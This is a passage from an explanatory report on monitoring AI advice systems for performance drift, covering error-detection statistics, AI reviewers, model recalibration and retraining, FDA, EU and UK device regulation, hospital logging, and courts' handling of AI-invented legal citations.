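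Luis and colleagues also tracked how often readers accepted the AI's findings. The rate stayed level at one trust. At the other, they estimated with a statistical model that the chance of acceptance rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth, although no individual reader crossed the control limits. The readers may have learned to trust a good tool, or they may have stopped checking it properly. The study couldn't determine which because it had no correct answers to compare against, but a hospital could find out by adding a few unannounced cases where it knows the AI is wrong.

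### How long reviewers need to notice a doubling of errors

Where outcomes never arrive, as with most chatbots, experts have to read a sample of the answers. Suppose that 2% of answers have always contained a serious error and the rate rises to 4%. The number of answers that experts need to review is

n = [1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is 0.02 and p₁ is 0.04. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The result is about 480 answers. At 50 reviews a week, that takes about ten weeks. A service that gives 10,000 answers a week makes 200 extra serious errors in each of them, or about 2,000 in total.

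Even after 480 reviews, the operator has a one in five chance of missing the rise. The estimate is also optimistic because it assumes that the operator knows the old rate exactly. If the 2% comes from a sample too, experts need to review about 1,140 answers from before the change and as many from after it. If the operator repeats the test every week without adjusting it, the chance of a false alarm over ten weeks is nearly one in five instead of one in twenty. A control chart avoids this problem because its limits allow for repeated checks.

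Targeted sampling can detect a rise in errors much faster. Suppose a tenth of the answers concern drug doses or filing deadlines, and 10% of these contain a serious error, compared with about 1.1% of the rest. The overall rate is still 2%. If errors double everywhere, experts who review only doses and deadlines need about 86 answers to detect the rise from 10% to 20%, which takes less than two weeks. But if the new errors are all in other answers, these experts will never find them. An operator could assign 40 of the 50 weekly reviews to doses and deadlines and choose the other 10 at random. It would then take about two weeks to detect a doubling of the error rate for doses and deadlines, and about 48 weeks to detect a doubling of the overall rate if all the new errors were in other answers.

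The fastest option is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which a program can ask every night and after every announced update. Suppose 12 of 500 answers go from right to wrong after an update, and two go from wrong to right. If the update had made no real difference, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time. Asking the same questions both times ensures that the difference doesn't come from one set being harder than the other.

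| What the operator checks | Answers needed | Time to detection | Extra serious errors by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers, 50 a week | 480 | 10 weeks | 2,000 |
| Answers on doses and deadlines, 50 a week | 86 | Under 2 weeks | 350 |
| 500 fixed questions every night | 500 | 1 day | 30 |

The last row applies only if a change to the system caused the rise and the fixed questions resemble what users ask. The score on the fixed set will stay the same if users start to ask harder questions, or if the law changes and nobody has corrected the answer key. The operator has to put the questions to the finished product, because testing the language model alone would miss a change to the hidden instructions or the document index. The operator also has to run each question several times, because a chatbot's answers can vary without any update.

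### AI reviewers

A language model can review all 10,000 answers the service produces each week, which partly makes up for its mistakes. If an AI reviewer flags 90% of serious errors and 5% of sound answers, it flags 6.7% of all answers when the true error rate is 2% and 8.4% when the rate doubles to 4%. The false flags make the increase harder to detect, so it takes about 1,800 answers instead of the 480 needed with a reviewer that makes no mistakes. The service still produces that many in less than two days.

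An AI reviewer can track changes in the advice only if the reviewer itself doesn't change. If an update raised the share of correct answers it wrongly flags from 5% to 6.7%, the share of all answers flagged would rise from 6.7% to 8.4% with no change in the advice. Experts therefore have to keep checking a sample of the reviewer's verdicts, including its approvals.

Flanders and colleagues tested AI reviewers for a commercial tool that flags possible bleeding in the brain. They collected 29,766 head scans from 14 hospitals and had nine language models read the summary of the radiologist's report on each scan and decide whether it described a bleed. They compared these verdicts with the tool's results. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the tool's agreement with the verdicts was 0.52 when GPT-4o was the only judge and 0.57 when the majority of all nine models decided.

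Flanders and colleagues conclude that a group of models is more reliable than one. But the scores measure how closely the tool agreed with the judges, not whether the judges were right. They do show that the same tool, on the same scans, can score higher or lower depending on who marks it. A hospital that switched judges from GPT-4o to the group halfway through the year would see the tool's scores rise even though the tool had not improved.

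Two radiologists also read 1,726 of the reports, most of them cases where the tool and the models disagreed. In 14%, the summary was too vague or incomplete to tell whether there was a bleed. On the rest, the best models had an AUC of only 0.78. The models often mistook scalp swelling for bleeding inside the skull, and a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of them make. Ordinary reports are probably easier. Flanders and colleagues cite a study of 332,809 scans in which a manual check of 200 reports found that GPT-4o had missed one bleed and that none of the reports were ambiguous.

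Another problem with using the reports as an answer key was that the radiologists could see the tool's result when they wrote them. If the tool missed a small bleed and this led the radiologist to miss it too, the report would describe a normal scan, and every AI judge that read the report correctly would mark the tool as right.

AI judges can also share the mistakes they are supposed to catch, which is why Cymbler and colleagues used a simple program to mark the French tax test. Suppose a chatbot tells German tenants that only a signed letter counts, and the judge learned the same outdated rule in training. The judge will approve every outdated answer. When the supplier fixes the chatbot, the judge will mark correct answers as wrong, so measured accuracy will fall even though the advice has improved.

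An AI judge from a different developer may not help, since it was probably trained on much of the same text. It is safer to give the judge the version of the law that applies, which is the idea behind version-aware retrieval. A simple program can replace the judge where the answer is a figure or an article number. Such a program can't easily check whether a letter of advice left out something important, so AI and human reviewers are most useful for that task.

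### Finding the cause and recalibrating

An alarm doesn't show what to repair. Rotalinti and colleagues recommend first checking whether performance has really fallen, then whether the patients or the measurements have changed, and then whether anyone has changed how staff record diagnoses. Sometimes the best repair doesn't involve changing the model. For example, if a new laboratory kit gives different readings, the hospital can convert them to the old scale.

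If a risk model still ranks patients well but misstates their risk, the simplest repair is recalibration, which maps each old prediction p to a new one, p′:

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a + b ln(p / (1 − p))

Recalibration replaces the log-odds x of each predicted risk with a + bx, and the hospital estimates a and b from recent outcomes. With a = 0 and b = 0.71, a predicted risk of 80% becomes 73% and one of 5% becomes 11%. As long as b is positive, the patients stay in the same order, so recalibration can't improve the AUC, which depends only on that order. But it requires only two new numbers, and Feng and colleagues note that such simple updates often work well in medicine, where new data arrive slowly.

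Even this small repair can trigger many more alerts. If a hospital alerts staff to any risk above 10%, the patient whose predicted risk went from 5% to 11% now triggers an alert, and many others may too. The hospital could move the threshold, but according to *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, a locally chosen threshold works only as long as new patients resemble those used to choose it. Recalibration can also do harm if successful treatment caused the apparent error, for the same reason as retraining in the septic shock example.

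### Retraining, and training for future drift

When the ranking itself has deteriorated, engineers can adjust the model with a few extra variables or retrain it from scratch. More complex updates can correct more complex drift but are more likely to fit noise in the data. Training on only the latest records risks catastrophic forgetting. Training on all records avoids this but may respond too slowly to a lasting change. Feng and colleagues suggest replaying old records to see which choice would have worked best.

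The outcomes used for retraining should also be assessed without knowledge of the model's predictions. Feng and colleagues describe an update to a model that predicts delirium in intensive care, where the diagnosis is partly a matter of judgement. The people who assessed the patients had to be kept from seeing the model's predictions, because a high score might have made them more likely to diagnose delirium, and the new model would then have been trained on diagnoses influenced by the old model's mistakes.

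Xiong and colleagues developed ADAPT, a method meant to reduce the need for retraining by preparing the model for future drift. It first fits a separate model to the data from each past year and from the current year. It then combines these models in different mixtures and keeps the mixtures that still predict well on current patients, as a rough picture of what the future might look like. Finally, it chooses the model with the best worst-case performance across these possible futures. A hospital needs to keep only the fitted models from earlier years, not the patient records from those years.

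Xiong and colleagues tested ADAPT on predicting suicide attempts among mental health patients at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. The loss in the table is the share of a newly trained model's advantage over chance that an older model no longer has:

loss = (AUC_new − AUC_old) / (AUC_new − 0.5)

If a new model's AUC is 0.80, a loss of 7.7% means that the old model's is about 0.777.

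| Training method | Average AUC in the same year | Loss after 2 years | Loss after 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| All years pooled | 0.800 | 5.1% | 12.1% |
| TransGLM, which borrows from similar years | 0.794 | 6.5% | 18.0% |
| Maximin, which guards against the worst past year | 0.730 | 3.5% | 5.2% |

Maximin's performance fell the least over eight years, but mainly because it started lower. A model trained only on the latest year started with an AUC of 0.763 and lost more than 17% over eight years, so training only on the newest data was a poor strategy here. ADAPT also did best when the researchers applied the Boston models to patients at Duke University's hospitals in 2020, with an average AUC of 0.800 compared with 0.771 for the pooled model.

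These results are good, but they come from simple regression models tested on past records for one type of prediction. ADAPT also assumes that future changes will resemble past ones, and Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that a new pandemic would require more than ADAPT. The same limit applies to law, since no mixture of old tenancy rules would have produced the rule that an email is enough.

### Going back, abstaining and withdrawing

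If an update caused the problem, the quickest repair may be to return to the previous version. Rotalinti and colleagues note that when a manufacturer intends to change a medical AI model, US regulators ask for a plan that includes a way to reverse harmful updates. Returning to an earlier version doesn't help if the patients or the law have changed. With a chatbot, it may also bring back an older knowledge cutoff, along with errors the update had fixed. It is possible only if the supplier has kept the old version and lets the customer use it.

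A system can also stay in use but abstain from some questions and refer them to a person. It can use a list of provisions amended since the model's cutoff to decide when to abstain. This works better than abstaining when the model is uncertain, which will not stop most stale advice because a model can apply an old rule without any sign of uncertainty, as ChatGPT-5.1 did in the German test. The drawback is that the system will also decline some questions it would have answered correctly, and some users, such as a tenant with a deadline the next day, may have nobody else to ask.

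Rotalinti and colleagues suggest that staff may need to suspend a system that diagnoses or prioritises patients while they investigate a sudden, large drift. Closer monitoring and a scheduled recalibration may be enough for small, gradual drift in a less critical system. They propose setting a warning threshold and a higher action threshold in advance, so that staff do not have to decide what counts as serious in the middle of a problem.

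Before releasing a repair, an operator can run the new version alongside the old one on the same cases without showing users the new version's advice. This exposes new errors before they reach users, but rare ones may not appear. If the new version makes no serious error on 100 questions about a rare disease, its true error rate on such questions could still be as high as 3%. Errors on these questions barely change overall accuracy, so the test needs enough rare and high-risk cases to report their results separately.

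Whether to withdraw a degraded system depends on what people would use instead. Suppose staff with a sepsis alarm once caught 70 of every 100 cases early and now catch 60. If they would catch 50 without the alarm, switching it off means missing ten more. But if staff have stopped looking closely at patients the alarm doesn't flag, they may do better without it. If they would catch 65, the hospital should switch it off until it works again.

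## Monitoring and assurance in medicine

A control chart protects patients only if someone runs it and acts on its alarms. That could be the advice system's developer, the regulator that authorised it, or the hospital that uses it. Whether any of them has a legal duty to do so depends largely on whether the system counts as a medical device.

### Which advice systems are medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Software can be a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, according to the American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025). But Congress has exempted some clinical decision support software, which helps professionals decide what to do. FDA updated its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback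 on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA considers whether the software supports or replaces a professional's judgement, and whether the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation.

This test is only about whether doctors are able to check the advice. The doctors who tested CORA could look up its sources, yet they often gave up a correct answer when a source seemed to support CORA's wrong one.

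The FDA does not currently oversee commercial chatbots, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. Whether a product is legally a medical device depends on its intended use, and under OpenAI's terms, its services are not for diagnosis or treatment. The FDA could therefore oversee a device that advises someone with chest pain but not a chatbot that gives the same advice.

By September 2026, FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that none of them used generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) seems to contradict this, because it cites an UpDoc product cleared in December 2025 as proof that a device with a language model can be cleared. The two sources may define generative AI differently, since Innolitics describes the product as a conversational interface to a fixed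 protocol. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device companies, told MedTech Dive that most makers of generative tools are keeping their products just outside the scope of regulation until FDA clarifies what it will require.

### Approving changes in advance

A maker that significantly changes an authorised device may need FDA's permission again, which discourages updates, including those that would repair a degraded model. A predetermined change control plan reduces this problem by letting FDA approve specified changes in advance. FDA accepted such plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

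The plan describes the changes the maker intends to make, how it will test them, and what could go wrong. For example, a company might get approval to retrain its sepsis model every year on recent records and release each new version without another application, as long as each one catches at least 80% of cases overall and at least 75% in every age group. Under this plan, the company couldn't release a version that caught 85% of cases overall but only 70% among patients over 80.

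Such a plan sets out how a maker may change a model, but it doesn't by itself ensure that anyone notices when the model needs changing. A regulatory expert in *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that under FDA's quality rules, a design change triggers new checks after release, but performance can drift without a design change. When Clalit's laboratories in Israel switched to a new test kit, the model's design stayed the same, so a rule of this kind would not have required anyone to recheck the model.

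### Why incident reports miss degradation

Device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. The American Hospital Association says the reporting form has no place for problems specific to AI, and suggests adding fields for the algorithm's stability and for differences between its training data and the patients it is now used on.

Better fields in incident reports would help only after someone suspects the software. Suppose an alarm that used to catch 80 of a hospital's 100 yearly sepsis cases now catches 70. Staff see 30 missed cases instead of 20, but each looks like the misses they were used to. The software hasn't crashed, and each patient was already seriously ill. Incident reports are better suited to catching sudden failures, such as an alarm that stops working, than a rise in a familiar kind of error.

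### Makers, hospitals and patients disagree

In September 2025, the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use and detect changes over time. According to Mondaq, the FDA noted that developers evaluate many of these devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device behaves in practice. The agency received more than 100 comments.

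Device makers mostly wanted the FDA to rely on existing rules. AdvaMed, a trade group, argued that new requirements could duplicate old ones and harm safety and innovation. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association listed makers' existing duties, such as gathering feedback, handling complaints and correcting faulty products, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. The association also suggested that locked models, which don't change on their own, may not need monitoring after release, MedTech Dive reports.

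Evidence from deployed systems is against that last suggestion. The four systems that Kopanitsa followed were all locked, and all became less well calibrated within two years. AdvaMed's point that no single monitoring method suits every device is stronger, because some outcomes take days to appear and others take years.

Hospitals and surgeons supported monitoring but said the software's makers should do it. The American Hospital Association argued that hospitals can't easily find flaws in software whose workings they can't see, and that some, especially rural ones, may lack the staff. It wanted standards that set performance measures, thresholds for investigation and a duty to keep users informed. But it asked FDA to exempt clinical decision support from these standards, partly because hospitals may need some tools for only a few months. Monitoring the exempt tools would then fall to hospitals,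 despite the difficulties the association described.

Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patient rights group, said that when a device goes wrong, patients face extra visits and tests and confusion about why their care has changed, but little of this appears in standard reports. Dan Noyes, an AI strategist with a chronic illness, asked for patients to be told when a model changes, according to MedTech Dive.

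Neither the maker nor the hospital can do all the monitoring. The maker knows when the software changed and can compare many hospitals, but the hospital has the records of what happened to patients. A rule that makes one of them responsible won't work unless the other shares its information, whether that is patient outcomes from hospitals or notice of updates from makers.

### FDA's 2026 discussion paper

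On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, with 26 questions for the public. These devices accept open-ended questions and can give varying answers, so nobody can test every possible case before release. The FDA suggests judging the risk on two axes.

The activity axis describes how independently the software acts. At the low end, it gives information without directing anyone to act, such as a score for the risk of a future heart attack. Software ranks higher if its information directs an action, such as by strongly recommending emergency care. Software that takes actions itself, such as prescribing a drug, ranks higher still, and highest if no professional supervises it, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026).

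The other axis is how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics places advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash low on this axis and advice on adjusting insulin high. Risk depends on both axes together. Software that autonomously prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than software that autonomously starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

FDA would look at what the software does rather than how its maker describes it. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction count as less directive. A chatbot that starts with general information can become more directive as a conversation goes on, so FDA is considering how to assess whole conversations. It would also count unnecessary trips to the emergency department as a harm. Otherwise, a maker could reduce missed emergencies by sending everyone there.

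Before release, the maker would test the finished product, not just the language model inside it. It would start with benchmark questions and then move to more realistic conditions, such as running the product in a clinic without showing its answers to staff. Innolitics lists ten areas the benchmarks could cover, including knowledge of current guidelines. FDA would treat false confidence about outdated information as a safety failure.

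After release, FDA suggests three kinds of monitoring:

- repeating the benchmark tests and comparing the results with thresholds set in advance
- having clinicians review a sample of real questions and answers
- watching for drift in the patients, the data or the underlying model.

Repeating the same tests would catch stale advice only if someone kept the answer key current.

According to MedTech Dive, the device's maker would be responsible for monitoring it, although clinicians, hospitals and insurers might have a role. The FDA also asks whether AI could do part of the monitoring, but an AI monitor could make the same mistakes as the device and so fail to catch them.

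### Less proof before release, more monitoring after

The paper's most important question is whether FDA should accept more uncertainty before release in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which has argued for this since 2024, points out that a study before release tests one version on one group of patients, months before the product goes on sale. Paying for the study can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Monitoring covers the version in use and the patients it is used on, and can reveal failures nobody predicted. Innolitics sells this kind of work to device makers, but its argument fits the evidence that a test on one date can't show how performance will change.

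The main objection is that monitoring finds errors after patients have received the advice. Reviewers who read a random sample of answers can take weeks to notice even a doubling of serious errors. The trade also requires a regulator that can act quickly on a bad result. Lenz thinks the ideas for monitoring after release may require new legal powers. She adds that the FDA has suggested a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it.

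None of this is policy yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes itself as neither draft nor final guidance, and leaves open whether the agency already has the necessary powers. Covington notes that FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and that the key guidance came years later.

### Responses to the paper

RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments. The division over responsibility had changed little since 2025. Provider groups again argued that developers should be responsible for the tools' safety because developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight.

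The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using two axes but warns that FDA has not clearly defined where a product belongs on them. If a small difference in classification meant a large difference in duties, makers would design products around the boundary instead of around the risk. For example, a maker could replace "go to the emergency department now" with "some people with these symptoms seek urgent care", which is less directive but would make a patient having a stroke more likely to stay at home.

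The Chamber also objects to treating tools as riskier just because patients use them. That objection is reasonable for tools that only help someone prepare for an appointment. But in the experiment by Bean and colleagues, members of the public using chatbots chose the right response less often than the same chatbots did alone. This result supports FDA's concern about who is using tools that help patients decide whether to seek care.

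Critics outside the industry think the paper covers too little. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at NYU, welcomed the attention to monitoring because she considers current standards too loose. She thinks vendors should make sure their products keep working, but said that in her experience they don't always do so, according to MedTech Dive.

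CTA, a technology trade association, has told FDA that there are few established protocols for who should monitor generative tools after deployment. CTA wants guidance but not burdensome mandates. RAPS reports that some of FDA's own advisers thought in 2024 that makers or health systems should be accountable, and some questioned whether FDA should be involved at all, since it doesn't regulate the practice of medicine.

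### Europe and the United Kingdom

EU law is more explicit that makers must look for degradation. Under the Medical Device Regulation, most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs an independent assessment before sale, and the maker must then actively collect data about it for as long as it is in use. The maker must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 if a patient has died or unexpectedly become seriously worse.

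The Regulation also requires the maker to send the authorities a trend report if less serious incidents become significantly more frequent or severe and this could affect the balance of benefit and risk. This comes close to a duty to report degradation, and it could apply even when no single error looks alarming. But the maker has to learn about enough errors to see a trend, which is difficult if hospitals treat a missed diagnosis as bad luck.

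The EU's AI Act also requires makers of high-risk systems, which include most AI devices that need an independent assessment, to monitor them throughout their lifetime and design them to keep logs automatically. Hospitals must monitor the systems in use, warn the maker about risks, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. Makers can have certain changes to a learning system assessed in advance, much as in an American change control plan.

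These high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act, as adopted in 2024, set them to start on August 2, 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest. Since August 2025, the Act has required suppliers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date and to give information to companies that build products on those models.

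Since June 16, 2025, makers in Great Britain have had more detailed duties to collect safety data and report incidents after sale. The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), also runs AI Airlock, a programme that works with makers to test how regulation could apply to new AI products. The MHRA convened the expert group whose advice on drift Rotalinti and colleagues reported. At a conference in Boston in October 2026, British and American officials discussed their work on frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

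### What hospitals do

A device that passed every test elsewhere can still fail in one hospital, for example because staff copied an alert threshold that suits another hospital's patients. Hospitals therefore need to test a device on their own patients before using it in care, and someone has to keep checking it afterwards.

Guidance on monitoring medical AI is mostly voluntary. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, advised hospitals to assign responsibility for AI to a governing body, test tools locally, monitor them, and share reports of safety problems confidentially. In May 2026, the American College of Radiology approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI, according to The Cancer Letter's *American College of Radiology approves first ever Practice Parameter* (2026). Under the parameter,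 radiology departments should keep an inventory of their AI tools, test them before use and watch for drift, according to Awesome Capital's *American College of Radiology issues AI practice parameters* (2026). Departments need the inventory to know which tools to monitor.

The figures in the US government brief on predictive AI imply that about 56% of all hospitals use predictive models and evaluate or monitor at least some of them after rollout. This is encouraging, but the figure would include a hospital that checked only one model out of 20, or one that checked each model only once. It also doesn't measure how many makers monitor their products, and Owens's experience is at best anecdotal evidence of that.

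Small hospitals would struggle to detect degradation even with enough staff, because they see too few cases. Detecting a fall in a sepsis alarm's sensitivity from 80% to 70% takes about 137 sepsis cases, with the same chances of error as in the earlier example of reviewing answers. A hospital with 40 cases a year would need more than three years. If 20 such hospitals pooled their results in a registry, they would have enough cases in about two months.

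The American College of Radiology runs such a service, Assess-AI, for imaging AI. Pooling works best for problems that affect every hospital, such as a bad software update. If one hospital replaces its laboratory equipment and only its alarm gets worse, the change will barely show in the average across all 20 hospitals. A registry therefore also has to report each hospital's results separately, though these will remain uncertain for small hospitals.

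### MedLog

Registries and committees need records of what the AI advised, which many hospitals don't keep in a consistent form. Noori and colleagues, who described the Clalit and Bern cases, propose a standard called MedLog. It is based on computer system logs, in which programs from many companies record events in a common format. Each time someone used a medical AI model, the hospital's system would create a record with nine fields: a header, the model, the user, the patient or other target, the inputs, any intermediate material, the output, the eventual outcome, and feedback.

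Such a record would make several kinds of degradation easier to investigate. If sepsis alerts doubled in March, a hospital could check whether the model's version, the patients or the laboratory values had changed that month. It could also find everyone who had received advice from a faulty version. Without the record, an investigator may not be able to find out what the AI advised. The doctors who treated the man with bromide poisoning, for example, never saw what ChatGPT had told him.

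To limit the cost, MedLog allows hospitals to record only a sample of low-risk uses and to delete details after a set time. But a sample may leave out the conversation that matters to an injured patient. The outcome field also depends on the hospital's follow-up. It may stay empty if the patient goes elsewhere, and a warning that led to successful treatment will look like a false alarm. MedLog would preserve the evidence needed to study such cases, but someone would still have to analyse it.

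### A chatbot that changes without notice

Suppose a supplier replaces the model behind a general chatbot. The new model is better on average, but it more often tells people with a swollen calf to rest and wait, when some of them have a blood clot. Who is responsible for noticing that this advice has become worse?

If the people asking are at home in the United States, probably nobody has a duty under medical device law. The chatbot isn't a regulated device, so the supplier doesn't need FDA's approval for the change, a change control plan or a monitoring programme. A doctor who later treats a patient for a clot in the lung may never hear about the chatbot. Hospital committees and MedLog don't help, because the conversation took place outside the hospital. The supplier could detect the problem with its own tests, if it chooses to run them. Otherwise, a lawsuit might reveal it a year later.

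A company that builds a regulated device on the same model is responsible for the finished device, even though it didn't make the change and may not know about it. According to Covington, FDA asks how makers should detect such updates and mentions contracts and technical controls as possibilities. The company could pay the supplier to keep a fixed version available, require notice of changes, or test the device with the same questions every night. A fixed version prevents unexpected updates, but its advice can still become outdated when guidelines change, and the supplier may eventually withdraw it.

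FDA also suggests a voluntary, confidential file in which a developer could describe its model's training and known failures, and its commitments to announce updates. Device makers could then refer to the file in their applications. But developers have little reason to disclose this information. A developer that earns most of its money from other industries might decline, although a large hospital group or device maker could refuse to buy from it.

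In the EU, the model's supplier already has to give some technical information to companies that build on the model. This information helps the device maker more than the person at home, who doesn't receive it and couldn't use it to tell whether the model's advice had got worse.

It may be possible to close this gap without regulating every chatbot as a medical device. Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA is considering whether independent organisations could maintain test questions and run benchmarks for devices. Such an organisation could also put private questions to the main consumer chatbots every week and publish any changes in their answers. It might catch the worse advice about swollen calves within days. It would probably miss problems that appear only after months of conversation with one person, as Scott Winters alleges happened to him, because only the supplier has enough of those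 conversations to study.

### Delay and unseen harm

Opponents of heavy duties argue that delay can also hurt patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that badly designed rules could delay access to useful tools and discourage investment. The argument is serious because some tools do help, as AI Consult did in Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi. Patients who wait an extra year for such a tool are harmed by errors it would have prevented, and nobody files incident reports about the tool's absence.

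Those who want stronger duties can point to harm that went unseen without them. Only an outside study revealed how many cases Epic's first sepsis model missed in Michigan. A duty to publish local results might have revealed this earlier.

An example with invented numbers shows when each argument is stronger. Suppose a tool would prevent 100 serious errors a week. If a regulator requires another 26 weeks of testing before release, clinicians make 2,600 errors that the tool would have prevented. Suppose instead that the tool is released without the extra testing, and a later update adds 200 errors a week. If nobody notices for 13 weeks, the update also causes 2,600 errors. The extra testing would not have prevented them, because it would have taken place before the update. A nightly set of test questions might have caught the problem in a day without delaying the release.

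Monitoring is usually a better safeguard than a longer trial against failures that begin after release, but testing before release is still the better protection against errors present from the start, especially severe ones that patients can't recover from. So the two sides disagree less about monitoring than about who should pay for it. If every hospital had to run its own programme, large academic centres could probably manage, but a rural hospital might decide to do without AI. According to the American Hospital Association, many hospitals without the staff for governance and monitoring have already decided not to use it. Shifting more of the work to makers and shared registries would let these hospitals' patients benefit too, though makers would presumably raise their prices to cover some of the cost.

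## Monitoring and assurance in law

Medical device rules, at least in Europe, require manufacturers to monitor their products after sale, but the rules on legal AI mostly bind the person who uses it. A lawyer is responsible for the briefs they sign and the advice they give, even if software drafted them. This protects clients if the lawyer checks the work properly, but it doesn't help people who take a chatbot's advice without seeing a lawyer.

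### The duty to check

In 2024, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 explained how lawyers' existing duties apply to generative AI. Competence includes understanding where a tool is unreliable, supervision covers colleagues' work with it, and candour means not misleading the court. Alabama's bar took the same approach in 2026. Its opinion also covers agentic AI, which can carry out several steps of a task on its own, but creates no new obligations, according to the National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026). The same duties bind solo practitioners and large firms, although the Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use Best Practices Under Existing Professional Conduct Rules* acknowledges that their resources differ.

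Under Opinion 512, how much a lawyer must check an AI tool's output depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who tests a tool on a small set of contracts and finds its summaries accurate may not have to reread every contract when using it to summarize a larger set. This is sensible until the supplier updates the tool, because the earlier test may not reflect the new version's accuracy.

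England's leading judgment, the High Court of Justice's *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), arose from a homeless man's claim for temporary housing while a council reviewed its decision not to help him. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five cases that don't exist. Haringey Law Centre, the charity that hired the barrister, didn't check them because it hadn't occurred to the staff involved that a barrister would cite invented cases. The council's solicitor looked for the cases and couldn't find them.

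The barrister denied using AI to prepare the claim. The court thought she had either included fake citations deliberately or used AI and denied it untruthfully. Either would have been contempt of court, but the judges decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly because they could not easily settle the facts that way. An earlier judge had already ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each.

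The judgment is important mainly because it applies the duty to check to so many people. Lawyers who use AI for research, or who rely on someone else's AI research, must compare the results with authoritative sources, such as the government's database of legislation, before they advise a client or address a court. Heads of chambers and managing partners must take practical steps to ensure that their colleagues comply, and judges in later cases will ask whether they took those steps.

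In August 2026, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, issued a warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026). It says that firms need systems to control the risks, and that supervisors may breach the rules if a junior colleague's false citations reach a court because nobody reviewed them properly. The SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to New Law Journal, but these cover only problems that somebody noticed.

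### What a signature covers

Since June 15, 2026, anyone who signs a court filing in Florida has had to vouch that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026) introduced this rule, which covers lawyers and people who represent themselves. Penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. A columnist in the NY Daily Record (2026) found it surreal that anyone had to write such a rule.

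Under the new wording, the signer promises that the cited authorities exist, but not that they are still good law. An overruled case exists, and a lawyer can cite it accurately. Another part of the rule requires good grounds for the document, but only to the best of the signer's knowledge, information and belief. The promise that the authorities exist has no such qualification. A signer who cites an invented case therefore breaks the rule even if the mistake was honest, while a signer who unknowingly relies on an overruled case may not. In its notice, the SRA similarly tells solicitors to make sure that the cases they cite are genuine, relevant and verifiable, but doesn't mention overruling.

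These rules focus on invented legal sources, which better models may soon make rare. The High Court said in 2025 that free chatbots could not do reliable legal research, but in the later Thai tests one leading model invented no sections of law. If fabrications continue to decline, a larger share of the remaining errors will involve outdated or misapplied law, and confirming that a case exists will catch fewer of them.

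Florida also stopped its lower courts from requiring filers to disclose their use of AI. Local courts had imposed differing requirements, and a judge can't tell from a disclosure whether a brief is accurate. But requiring filers to name the AI product and version could add information that court records rarely include.

California's governor has signed a law that limits the use of AI in legal practice, according to Law360's *Newsom Signs New AI Worker Protections, Atty Limits*. Carolino (2026) reports in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use* that California is one of the first US states to explicitly regulate lawyers' use of generative AI.

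### Uneven penalties

Some judges punish misuse severely. In *Rivera v. Triad Properties*, a federal court in Alabama suspended a lawyer from practising in its district for three months, removed the lawyer and the firm from the case, and made them pay more than $47,000 in fees, according to the UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. Courts also punish errors other than invented cases. An Illinois court ordered a law firm to pay $49,500 and one of its lawyers $10,000 over a brief that misrepresented the law 14 times.

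Other judges have not sanctioned lawyers for similar errors. In July 2026, a federal judge in Michigan found that a government lawyer had cited a nonexistent case, probably invented by AI, but imposed no sanction. On the same day, a federal appeals court reminded a lawyer to take care after he or she filed a brief full of false citations, over the objection of a judge who wanted sanctions. The UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes both cases.

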